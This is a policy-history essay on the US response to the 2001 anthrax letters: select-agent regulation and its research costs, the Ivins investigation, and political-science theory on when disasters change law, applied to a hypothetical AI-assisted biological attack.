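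The CDC replied that it helps laboratories find others to take their samples and has often paid for the shipping. Casadevall answered that the paperwork takes time that busy doctors and researchers do not have. A hospital that finds a select agent in a patient's sample is exempt from registration, but only if it reports the finding and then transfers or destroys the microbe within days. Destroying it is easier, but *Microbial threat lists* (Casadevall and Relman, 2010) points out that this could hamper the investigation of a future attack, because investigators trace a strain by comparing it with others in collections. Morse is more cautious, noting that it is also unclear how many collections had already been lost to a lack of steady funding before the rules existed.

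### The cost of a paper

The most careful study of the effect on research came from Elizabeth Casman and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who published it in May 2010. They compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. For a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not on the list. They counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations, and divided the number of papers by the federal research money for each organism. Morse gives the results:

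| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

This is the source of the frequent claim that the rules made research two to five times as expensive. That range includes a general rise in costs, since the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose by half with no new rules. With that rise removed, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

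Even these lower figures can't be due entirely to the rules. Morse notes that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research being done, or for the rising cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. The rapid increase in funding is another likely cause. Much of the money went to buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers per dollar, and any field would lose some efficiency absorbing so much money so quickly.

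Researchers' accounts are better evidence that the rules themselves caused delay. Some told Casman that the paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money was being spent on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that clearance for the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to obtain a virus sample taken from an American soldier who had died of a haemorrhagic fever, because the sample was in Germany. The Army adds its own requirements, so civilian laboratories may have been delayed less.

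Defenders of the rules can point out that the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after 2002 and that new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that American scientists did not leave en masse and that a few "gatekeeper" institutions did not come to dominate the field, contrary to critics' predictions. Research spread to more institutions, and the Army collaborated more than before, though international work on anthrax declined. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check the most effective part of the system.

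The country got more research on its most feared pathogens, but each paper cost more. The rules' effect on security is less clear. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of incidents involving select agents, of which 88 concerned losses, 639 concerned accidental releases and none concerned theft. Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, out of 3,412 shipments between laboratories, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping company had destroyed the package by mistake. This good record could mean either that the rules deterred thieves or that hardly anyone was trying to steal anything.

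The rules also work much better for some agents than for others. Casadevall and Relman accept that the rules are important for smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, and for Ebola, which is hard to find there. But anthrax still breaks out among North American livestock, so locking up laboratory samples does little to stop a determined person with the right training from looking for it elsewhere.

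### The Butler case

Many scientists formed their view of the new rules from the prosecution of Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University. On 13 January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours. Butler eventually told them that he had destroyed the vials by accident. Television stations across the country showed him in handcuffs.

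Most of Butler's convictions concerned money rather than plague, according to the Fifth Circuit's appeal judgment, *United States of America v. Thomas Campbell Butler* (2005). Four days before he reported the loss, the university had written to him about an investigation into his contracts with drug companies, under which half of the fees went to him personally. Prosecutors first brought 15 charges, mostly about plague, and later added 54 about money. In November 2003 the jury convicted him on 47 of the 69. Of these, 44 concerned the contracts, and three concerned a single shipment of plague samples to Tanzania, sent without the required permit and with a misleading label. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of nine charges of transporting plague illegally. He had faced up to 240 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare* (2004),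 and received two. The appeal court upheld the convictions and the sentence.

Butler's plague convictions rested on export and hazardous-goods rules, not on the 2002 act. The judges noted that he had shipped dangerous materials correctly more than 30 times in the 1990s. The Scientist's *Of Cuffs and Custodians* notes that the original indictment did not allege any breach of the new select-agent rules, which took effect only in February 2003, after he had reported the vials missing. But the case showed how federal agents and prosecutors now treated a missing sample. In the survey in which nearly all investigators supported regulation, many also feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. That fear gives scientists a reason to choose a different field or to hesitate before reporting a loss, and such delays would weaken a system that depends on prompt reports.

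### An old law extended

After the letters, Congress extended its 1996 rules on transferring dangerous pathogens to cover possession and use. The heading of the 2002 act's main section on pathogens describes it as a codification of the 1996 provisions "with amendments". The act kept a list of agents, the three medical criteria for choosing them and the four requirements for transfers, which now also applied to possession and use. In 2001, the U.S. House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have inserted "possession and use" directly into section 511 of the 1996 law. In the final version, Congress moved the rules into the main public health statute and repealed the old subsections.

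The same had been true in 1996, when officials looking for a response to Harris found existing controls on animal and plant diseases and wrote similar ones for human diseases. In both cases legislators knew of a gap and had a text they could amend, which helps explain why they acted quickly. Project BioShield, which needed a new kind of contract and a new fund, took two years and ten months.

Germany shows how much the existing law mattered. It had a wave of anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new biosecurity legislation. German law already treated dangerous microbes as a matter of public health and workplace safety, and since 1900 it had required scientists who worked with them to hold a state licence. The comparison with the United States is imperfect because Germany had not suffered a real attack, but German law also had fewer gaps.

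The American system still rests on the 2002 act, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, although it only partly covers made-to-order genetic material. It has also become a model for people who want to regulate AI, and *AI Behind Closed Doors (2025)* cites it as an example of the government controlling something dangerous during research, long before anyone sells or releases it.

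The extended framework still treated all listed agents alike, as the 1997 rule had. This mattered little while the rule applied only to shipments, but after 2002 every laboratory that held a listed agent needed background checks and a security plan, whether the agent was smallpox or a disease of grass. The government had to take soybean rust, a crop disease, off the list partly because scientists urgently needed to study it. In 2009 a federal advisory board recommended that the government shorten the list or divide it by risk. President Obama ordered the change in July 2010, after the single standard had been in force for more than seven years, and officials then picked out 13 agents for the strictest controls, including new measures against dangerous insiders.

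## Did the response after 2001 fit the attack that had happened?

Congress and the Bush administration designed most of the response to the anthrax letters before anyone knew who had sent them. They were preparing for a foreign terrorist group or hostile state that might attack again on a much larger scale. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was an American scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory. If that is right, the government had spent years expanding the kind of institution the anthrax came from, although much of what it bought would have been useful against any attacker.

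### The first suspects

The notes in the envelopes pointed to Islamist terrorists. They carried the date of the September 11 attacks and ended with "Allah is great". The government already expected a second attack. The president's staff went through a long daily list of possible plots, and the director of the FBI warned of 300 potential terrorists in the country, according to Ard's (2023) review of the historian Melvyn Leffler's book *Confronting Saddam Hussein*. On 22 October 2001, anthrax turned up on a machine that opened letters at a Secret Service facility, which suggested that someone had sent a contaminated letter to the White House too. In The American Prospect's *Remembering Anthrax*, a person close to the president called the attacks "the thing that changed everything".

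A false news story did much to raise suspicion of Iraq. On 26 October ABC News reported that tests had found bentonite, a clay, in the powder sent to Senator Daschle, and described the additive as a signature of Saddam Hussein's weapons programme. No test had found bentonite, according to David Willman, a reporter and author of a book about the case, in Time's *Was There an Anthrax Push into War With Iraq?* The powder did contain silicon, which can help spores float. But the National Research Council, which reviewed the science at the FBI's request, reported in 2011 that the silicon was inside the spores' coats, not on the surface, where a weapons maker would need it.

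Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told Willman he had assumed Iraq was behind the letters. Tom Ridge, who ran homeland security, said some people at the White House had been "absolutely certain" of it, and in retrospect called their views "conclusions without facts". Bush wrote in his memoirs that a European intelligence service had also told the Americans it suspected Iraq.

### The letters and the war in Iraq

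On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, held up a vial of white powder at the United Nations. He said that less than a teaspoon of dry anthrax had killed two postal workers, and that Saddam Hussein had not accounted for even one teaspoonful of Iraq's anthrax. Powell did not accuse Iraq of sending the letters, but Willman thinks he invited the audience to make the connection. Senator Tom Harkin, a liberal Democrat, had mentioned the letters the previous October before voting to authorise the war. Christopher Meyer, Britain's ambassador in Washington at the time, later testified that the anthrax scare had "steamed up" the administration and helped turn it against Saddam, according to a press report quoted in emptywheel's *Anthrax Attack Used to Justify the Iraq War*.

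Weisberg, in *The Bush Tragedy*, goes further and claims that the anthrax attacks led to the invasion of Iraq. That is probably too strong. Wolfowitz and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had signed a public letter in 1998 calling for Saddam's removal, and Congress passed an act supporting it that year. In the week after September 11, before anyone knew of the anthrax, Wolfowitz wrote that even a 10% chance of Iraqi involvement in the hijackings would make Iraq a top priority. Stieb (2023), in *Confronting the Iraq War*, uses this record to argue that Bush's advisers had given up on containing Iraq well before 2001. The timing also weakens Weisberg's claim, because the invasion came seventeen months after fear of anthrax peaked in the autumn of 2001. Schoenfeld (2023), in *Was the Iraq War a Foreseeable Blunder?*, points out that even the administration's hawks were not urging all-out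 war that autumn.

How much the letters mattered depends on why one thinks the United States went to war in Iraq. Leffler treats fear of another attack as one of the main reasons, and the letters clearly added to that fear. Ard says the unsolved case raised the stakes over Iraq. The historians whom *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) calls the hegemony school believe the war was meant to preserve and extend American power. On their account, the letters mainly helped to persuade other people to support it. On either view, the letters contributed to the war, but nobody can properly separate their effect from that of September 11.

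### Hatfill and Ivins

The investigation moved much more slowly than Congress. Doctors had mistaken the first skin infections for spider bites, and officials suspected terrorism only after two employees of the same Florida publisher happened to go to the same hospital with anthrax in their lungs. FBI teams swabbed 621 mailboxes in New Jersey to find where the sender had posted the letters. In August 2002, two months after Bush signed the registration law, they settled on one across the street from Princeton University. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators did not know in those early years whether a state, a terrorist group or an individual was responsible.

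In the same month the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, from 1997 to 1999. Several people had reported him. He could have obtained the Ames strain there, he seemed to know how an attack by mail might work, and he had filled several prescriptions for Cipro, the antibiotic approved for inhaled anthrax. Each of these facts had an innocent explanation. Biodefense specialists often drew up scenarios for such attacks as training, and Hatfill had a persistent infection that doctors treat with Cipro. Newspaper columns added false claims, including that his anthrax vaccinations were up to date. He was a virologist, and Willman found no record that he had ever handled anthrax, which is a bacterium. The government eventually paid him $5.82 million and gave him a letter exonerating him.

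The FBI identified another suspect through genetics. When scientists grew bacteria from the letters, some colonies looked unusual and had distinctive mutations. Contractors developed tests for four of the mutations, and the FBI used them on more than a thousand samples of the Ames strain collected from laboratories. In 2007 it concluded that the spores descended from those in a single flask at Fort Detrick, labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, had created the batch in 1997 and looked after it since. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where it was kept.

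The rest of the case against Ivins was circumstantial. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not give investigators a good reason. They also believed that he had submitted misleading samples from his flask in 2002. The Princeton mailbox stood outside the office of a college sorority he admitted being obsessed with. The Department of Justice argued that his motive was to save the anthrax vaccine research he had worked on for over twenty years, which was being heavily criticised and which he feared the Army would end. After the letters, the programme was "suddenly rejuvenated". If this theory is right, the attacker wanted something like the response that followed.

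Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no jury heard the evidence. Prosecutors named him as the sole culprit that August and closed the case in February 2010.

### What the science could show

The National Research Council found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another laboratory's bacteria, and the FBI had not explored this possibility rigorously. Even if the spores came from the flask, someone had to grow at least one more batch before filling the envelopes. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the origin of the anthrax. It had not reviewed the ordinary police work and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

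A second review, GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), found that the contractors' tests had generally met the FBI's standards, but that one contractor had skipped a step meant to show whether its test was accurate enough. The FBI had also not calculated how uncertain its results were. Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed* reports that one test missed the mutation 43% of the time. The FBI was using the tests to rule laboratories out, so a missed mutation could clear one that should have stayed under consideration. Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014) describes another of GAO's findings, in which a colleague of Ivins submitted two samples of anthrax from the flask RMR-1029, and one tested positive for every marker while its duplicate tested negative for all of them. An FBI team had recommended experiments in 2007 to find out whether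 the mutations were unique to the flask, but the bureau never did them.

Ivins's colleagues raised a more practical objection. Patricia Worsham, who later headed bacteriology at Fort Detrick, testified that in 2001 the laboratory did not have the facilities to make spores like those in the letters, according to PBS's *New Documents Cast Doubt on Federal Anthrax Case*. In July 2011, Justice Department lawyers seemed to agree with her in a filing that defended the government against a lawsuit by the widow of Robert Stevens, the first victim. The department explained that it had meant only the rooms where Ivins kept the flask, as CIDRAP News' *DOJ defense of Army lab stirs up anthrax case controversy* (2011) recounts. Ivins's lawyer has argued that one person could not have done the work in the time available without somebody noticing. Science cannot settle that question either, because the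 National Research Council's estimate of the time needed ranged from two or three days to several months.

The FBI replied that it had never relied on the genetics alone. Willman finds the whole body of evidence convincing. ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*, part of a joint investigation that was critical of the FBI, accepts that "much of the case remains unchallenged". Rush Holt, a scientist and then a congressman from New Jersey, wanted an independent inquiry into the whole affair. Ivins is the most likely culprit anyone has named, but the government overstated its case when it claimed to have proved his guilt.

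The evidence is stronger for the broader conclusion that the anthrax came from a research laboratory. Scientists have recorded the Ames strain in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The strain went from there to Fort Detrick, which shared it with other laboratories, most of them American. Tests on samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly tried to make anthrax found inconsistent traces of Ames DNA but no live bacteria, and the National Research Council wanted scientists to examine the samples more thoroughly. The rest of the evidence suggests that the attacker, whether or not it was Ivins, had access to a laboratory or help from someone who did.

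### More people with access

The response gave many more people access to anthrax and other potential weapons. Willman said in 2011 that well over 200 university and private laboratories were studying them, and that the government had recruited thousands more researchers to handle them. Roughly 13,000 people were approved for access by 2012, but the exact increase is unknown because there was no register in 2001.

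The best count covers laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest, where scientists use sealed suits or cabinets to work on viruses such as Ebola. GAO told Congress in 2007 that the United States had five of these before the attacks and would soon have fifteen. The increase is only a rough guide to the danger from anthrax, which scientists can study at lower levels. GAO's larger complaint was that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the number of high-containment laboratories (levels 3 and 4) or judging their combined risk. In 2009 it called for a single body to oversee their growth. Four years later it reported that the government still had no national assessment of how many laboratories it needed.

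The risk grows with the number of people who have access, even if almost all of them are trustworthy. If each person has the same small chance of misusing a pathogen in a given year, doubling the number of people doubles the risk, unless screening or supervision improves. Willman called the expansion a gamble that new medicines would justify the added opportunity for "another wayward insider". A scientist with permission to grow bacteria can remove a tiny amount without taking a vial, leaving the inventory looking right. His opponents can point to the absence of reported thefts, but that does not show that none occurred.

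The background checks introduced in 2003 relied on government databases and were poorly suited to detecting someone like Ivins. He had told the Army on routine medical forms that he was taking medication for mental disorders, but his superiors never investigated whether he was fit to handle anthrax. According to Willman, the Army was stricter with staff who handled nuclear or chemical weapons, and took them off sensitive work at the first sign of instability. Ivins still had an office at Fort Detrick when FBI agents searched it in November 2007.

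Bush signed an executive order on laboratory security in January 2009, five months after prosecutors had named Ivins. It set up a working group to review the rules, including how laboratories vetted their staff. After President Obama's 2010 order, officials singled out 13 agents that became known as Tier 1, and the regulations for them came out in October 2012. The regulations required laboratories with Tier 1 agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access, keep assessing them afterwards, and have a way for colleagues to report concerns. The main requirements came into force in the spring of 2013, more than eleven years after the letters, whereas Congress had taken eight months to pass the registration law.

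Willman blames part of the delay on leaders of the biodefense field, who he says successfully opposed tighter controls. They had some reasonable grounds. A federal advisory board recommended against a national personnel reliability programme in 2009 because it saw little evidence that such schemes could identify the rare dangerous employee. Scientists might also avoid treatment for depression if they thought they would lose their jobs for seeking it. The Tier 1 rules might well have caught someone like Ivins, who showed many warning signs, but nobody can prove that they would have.

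### Help against any attacker

Defenders of the response usually argue that most of it did not depend on who sent the letters. Antibiotics work equally well on spores from al-Qaeda and spores from Fort Detrick, and in 2001 about 10,000 people who might have been exposed took antibiotics as a precaution. Between October and December, public health laboratories in the Laboratory Response Network tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax. The government had set up the network in 1999, so its performance in 2001 is an argument for preparing before an attack. But the money that came after the attack strengthened the network, and when mpox spread in the United States in 2022, the network's laboratories could test for the disease from the start.

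Officials also used the stockpile against mpox. The main vaccine in that outbreak was the newer smallpox vaccine that the government had supported through Project BioShield, and it protects against mpox because the two viruses are related. The project had therefore helped develop a vaccine for a disease that hardly anyone had in mind in 2004. But the government had let nearly all the doses in the American stockpile expire before the outbreak, and officials had to wait for new supplies while people queued at clinics.

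This defence doesn't cover every part of the response. Outdoor air samplers could not have detected spores leaking from an envelope in a mailroom, and the smallpox vaccinations of 2003 made sense only if an enemy had the virus. The detectors that the Postal Service installed in its sorting plants fitted the actual attack much better. The expansion of research laboratories is the hardest part to judge, because the same work that may produce a vaccine also trains more people to handle the pathogen. The expansion would have been easier to defend if the government had introduced rules for insiders at the same time.

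Officials could not reasonably have waited seven years for the FBI's conclusion before preparing for another attack, and in October 2001 a foreign enemy was a sensible first guess. But they made large and lasting commitments based on that guess, and by the time the FBI reached a different conclusion, the laboratories were open and the contracts signed. The government then added insider rules without shrinking the enlarged system. After an AI-assisted attack, officials would probably act just as quickly on the first account of who was responsible and what the AI had done, and what they had already built would make a later correction harder to act on.

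## When does a disaster change policy, and when does it not?

The death toll of a disaster does not determine how much policy changes. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and Congress passed two laws on dangerous pathogens within eight months. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet for years afterwards the government put few lasting limits on the riskiest research with viruses. For about forty years, political scientists have studied why some disasters change policy more than others. Their work helps separate what was peculiar to 2001 from what could happen again.

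### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy to find out why Washington suddenly takes up some subjects while others of equal importance wait for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently of each other. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the streams as problems, which compete for officials' attention; proposals, which specialists develop; and politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians think the public mood is.

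Policy can change when a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics come together. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows close quickly, so it helps to have a proposal ready. People Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs" spend years promoting a proposal and attach it to a suitable problem when one comes along, so the solution is often older than the problem. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, gives the USA PATRIOT Act as a textbook case, because the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks was set up more than a year after them and reported long after the act had passed.

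Officials may notice a problem because a statistic worsens, an existing programme is failing, or a focusing event occurs, such as a crisis or disaster. But Kingdon thought that focusing events rarely change much unless people were already worried about the problem or a similar event soon follows. A plane crash that looks like a fluke can look like part of a trend if another happens soon after. Birkland applies this to 2001, when the anthrax letters and the hijackings came so close together that each made the other more frightening.

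### Which events have changed the law

Thomas Birkland of North Carolina State University made Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event something researchers could measure. He defined it as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell how much influence one has had until later. He looked for effects over the following two years.

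The anthrax letters fit this definition well, but an AI-assisted attack might not. If the attacker released a contagious virus, doctors would first see what looked like a natural outbreak, and officials might suspect an attack well before the public did. News of the AI system's part could come weeks or months later. DeLeo and colleagues found that long crises can open several policy windows, so Congress might respond first to the disease and later to the AI.

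*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The clearest case of a disaster changing the law was the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the accident. Television showed oil-covered birds in what viewers thought of as untouched wilderness. Environmental groups testified to Congress more often than before and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less and talked about spills in general.

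The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did no visible damage, so the nuclear industry was eager to testify and argued that its layers of safety equipment had worked. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that the industry's political support had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident that many people think ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. An AI company whose safeguards had blocked some of an attacker's requests could also argue that they had worked, but that argument would be much harder to make if people had died.

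School shootings get a lot of attention but lead to little new law. Birkland and his colleague Regina Lawrence found that after the Columbine massacre of 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of money for youth programmes. Congress passed harsher penalties and more funding for school security, measures that were within its powers and that enough members could support. Birkland, who once assumed that a disaster would make the cause of a problem clearer, now thinks that it usually produces many explanations, each tied to a remedy that somebody favours, and that few of these remedies make much progress.

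A new law also doesn't prove that anyone has learned from the disaster. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters send more money to existing institutions without any review of whether they work. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) shows how strongly politicians prefer relief to prevention. From 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal programme for reducing future damage from natural disasters received less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. One study he cites estimated that each dollar spent on prevention saves four. But voters remember who sent help after a flood, and hardly anyone campaigns for measures against the next one. The Bush administration easily ended Project Impact, a federal scheme that helped towns prepare for disasters, because no law had established it and few people defended it. Very little biodefense spending after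 2001 went to prevention either.

### The Tokyo attack and the law of 1996

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. According to a senator's statement in the Congressional Record (1996), the attack killed 12 people and injured about 5,000, and a mistake in the delivery system prevented far more deaths. The cult had also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, with no known casualties, but the sarin attack got the world's attention. Congress later cited attacks in Japan as a reason for legislating, and its findings in the U.S. Code (2018) describe them as chemical.

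A Senate subcommittee held hearings on the cult later in 1995. In June 1996, senators Sam Nunn, Richard Lugar and Pete Domenici proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. "We are not prepared at home now," Nunn said in the debate (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997*, 1996). The amendment became Title XIV of the *FY97 National Defense Authorization Act* (1996), enacted on 23 September, eighteen months after the attack. It provided for training and equipping state and local emergency workers, a federal team for chemical and biological emergencies, and regular tests of the country's readiness.

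The attack was only one reason for this law. Nunn relied mainly on a report that called the theft of Soviet nuclear weapons or material the most serious threat to national security. Senator Arlen Specter listed North Korean missiles, Iraq's biological weapons and Chinese missile sales to Pakistan before he mentioned the cult. Two of the amendment's three parts, on securing weapons in the former Soviet Union and stopping smugglers at borders, built on a programme that Nunn and Lugar had already started. The Oklahoma City bombing, a month after the Tokyo attack, had also made Americans worry about terrorism at home.

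Even so, the Tokyo attack probably explains much of the part on domestic preparedness. The hearings were about the attack, and it made chemical terrorism hard to dismiss as far-fetched. The sponsors also had a bill that Congress had to pass anyway, and no industry stood to lose from training firefighters. The first AI-assisted biological attack may also happen abroad, and the Tokyo case suggests that Congress could still respond, especially with money and training.

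### Covid-19 and research on dangerous viruses

DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, even though it dominated politics as few events have. It was rare and did enormous harm, but it was global, it arrived over weeks, and American officials knew of the danger before most of the public. The researchers examined the eleven Covid-19 laws Congress passed between March and August 2020, including an economic relief package worth about $2 trillion. All of them dealt with the pandemic's effects, and none was meant to prevent another one.

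DeLeo and colleagues thought larger reforms were likely once the emergency had passed. Policy on dangerous virus research changed little for years. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens by institutions in certain countries of concern. The White House published broader rules in May 2024, to take effect a year later, but President Trump ordered their replacement the day before they were due to start.

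The government had responded faster than this to much less serious incidents. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody died, but that October the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and the pause lasted until the end of 2017. Scientists had already been arguing about such experiments for three years, so a proposal already existed, and everyone agreed on what had gone wrong in the laboratories.

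People still disagree about what caused Covid-19, and this is the most common explanation for the lack of new limits on laboratory work. Such limits might have prevented the pandemic if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but not if it spread from animals at a market. By early 2025 the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, the last two with low confidence, while several other intelligence agencies favoured natural spread. Supporters of tighter rules can answer that laboratory experiments might cause a future pandemic, whatever caused this one. That is a sensible argument, but politicians who accepted it would be acting on a possible danger that may have had nothing to do with Covid-19.

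Others blame polarisation. Views on the origin of Covid-19 soon followed party lines, and many scientists came to see calls for tighter rules as attacks on their colleagues. The parties could still agree on some measures. In March 2023 the House voted 419 to 0 to declassify intelligence on the origin, after the Senate had passed the same bill without objection. Unlike tighter rules, the bill did not restrict laboratories' experiments.

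A third explanation is fatigue. Congress spent the months of greatest attention on hospitals, businesses and the unemployed, and by the time it could have turned to prevention, voters wanted to forget the pandemic. This explanation fits Birkland's evidence on natural disasters, but it doesn't explain why the government acted in 2025, when the public was surely no more interested than it had been in 2022.

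The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 probably mattered most in the early years, because it gave opponents of new rules a good reason to wait and gave each party its own version of events. Trump issued his order in 2025 without decisive new evidence, after the change of president had brought to power people who already believed in a laboratory leak. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals had been there for years and only the politics changed. After an AI-assisted attack, an argument about whether the AI had made any difference could delay new rules in the same way.

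### The treaty the letters did not revive

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. It has 189 member states but no inspectors (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), and it depends largely on voluntary reporting. From 1995, diplomats in Geneva negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. By 2001 they had a full draft, but the Bush administration rejected the protocol on 25 July. American officials said it would not catch countries that cheated and would expose military and commercial secrets.

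The first anthrax letters were posted in September 2001, less than eight weeks after the United States rejected a proposed protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The attacks were frightening proof of the danger, the protocol's text was finished, and the convention's members could discuss it at a major review conference that November. The United States still opposed the protocol. On the last day of the conference, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. Member states did not set up a new group to consider verification until December 2022.

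On 1 November 2001, President Bush responded to the anthrax letters by proposing that every country pass criminal laws against biological weapons and improve the security of its pathogens. Neither measure would bring foreign inspectors into American laboratories. His officials could also argue that the letters supported their opposition to the proposed inspection protocol. They suspected Iraq, which had joined the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated, and a protocol aimed at governments would have done little to stop a lone attacker. Supporters of the protocol took the letters as proof that the ban needed enforcing. The letters drew attention to biological weapons but did not change either side's view of the protocol.

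AI has revived calls for an international agreement. James Lewis (2026) considers them unrealistic in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. He argues that a treaty needs a shared sense of danger, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis created, and a shared belief that governments must act on it. He sees neither in China or Russia. He also thinks that each additional country makes agreement harder, and that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. Inspection is also difficult because the same equipment can make medicines and weapons, and negotiators once considered restricting even breweries.

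Lewis is more persuasive about diplomacy than about the weapons. He says biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and his short list of past uses leaves out the anthrax letters. An attack could also create the shared fear he finds missing, particularly if the disease spread to several major powers. Prior writes that governments face growing pressure to give the convention a way of checking compliance, and cites a public warning in October 2026 from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service.

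Governments have options other than a treaty with inspectors. In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to make it illegal for terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. China and Russia voted for it. Only fifteen countries had a vote, which dealt with Lewis's worry about too many participants, and none of them had to let inspectors into its laboratories. After an AI-assisted attack, a similar resolution is easier to imagine than a treaty limiting what AI models can do. It would also be weaker, since many governments have been slow to carry out Resolution 1540.

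### Five conditions

Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* examines the conditions under which a disaster changes policy, including media attention, advocacy groups and ideas that already exist. Together with the cases above, it suggests that a proposal has the best chance after an attack when people agree on who or what was to blame, someone has already written the proposal, an organised group is pushing for it, powerful groups would lose little from it, and the decision comes soon after the event.

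| Event and proposal | Agreed culprit or cause | Text ready | Organised supporters | Low cost to powerful groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez*: oil spill law | Yes | Yes | Environmental groups | No | Law in 17 months |
| Tokyo attack: US preparedness | Yes | Partly | Senators and security experts | Yes | Law in 18 months |
| Anthrax letters: pathogen registration | Culprit unknown, but the gap in the law was clear | Yes | Security and health officials | Mostly | Law in 8 months |
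| Anthrax letters: verification protocol | Disputed | Yes | Arms control groups, many governments | No | Rejected |
| School shootings: gun control | Disputed | Yes | Yes, on both sides | No | Little federal law |
| Covid-19: limits on virus research | Disputed | Partly | Few | No | Few limits for five years |

The anthrax letters show that Congress can act without knowing the culprit. Suspicion first fell on foreign terrorists, but in November 2001 the FBI published a profile of a lone offender inside the United States, and the registration law passed the following year with the case still unsolved. Whoever sent the letters had obtained anthrax bacteria, so Congress only had to agree that the government should know who kept them. A ready text helped the law pass quickly, but the protocol failed even though it also had a complete draft.

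A disaster is more likely to change policy when the change doesn't burden powerful groups, but their opposition can be overcome. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 despite the oil industry's objections. The harm was visible on television, the company responsible was obvious, and environmental groups were already organised. An AI company could be just as easy to blame if investigators found that its model had guided an attacker through the crucial steps. Developers of open-weight models might be harder to blame, because the attacker could have altered the model and nobody would have a record of how it had been used.

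Delay partly results from the other conditions, because disputes over blame and strong opposition both take time. It can also make change less likely, as attention moves on and opponents organise. But policy can still change years later if a review or a new president reopens the question. The rules on laboratory insiders took effect more than eleven years after the anthrax letters, and Trump's order came more than five years after the pandemic began.

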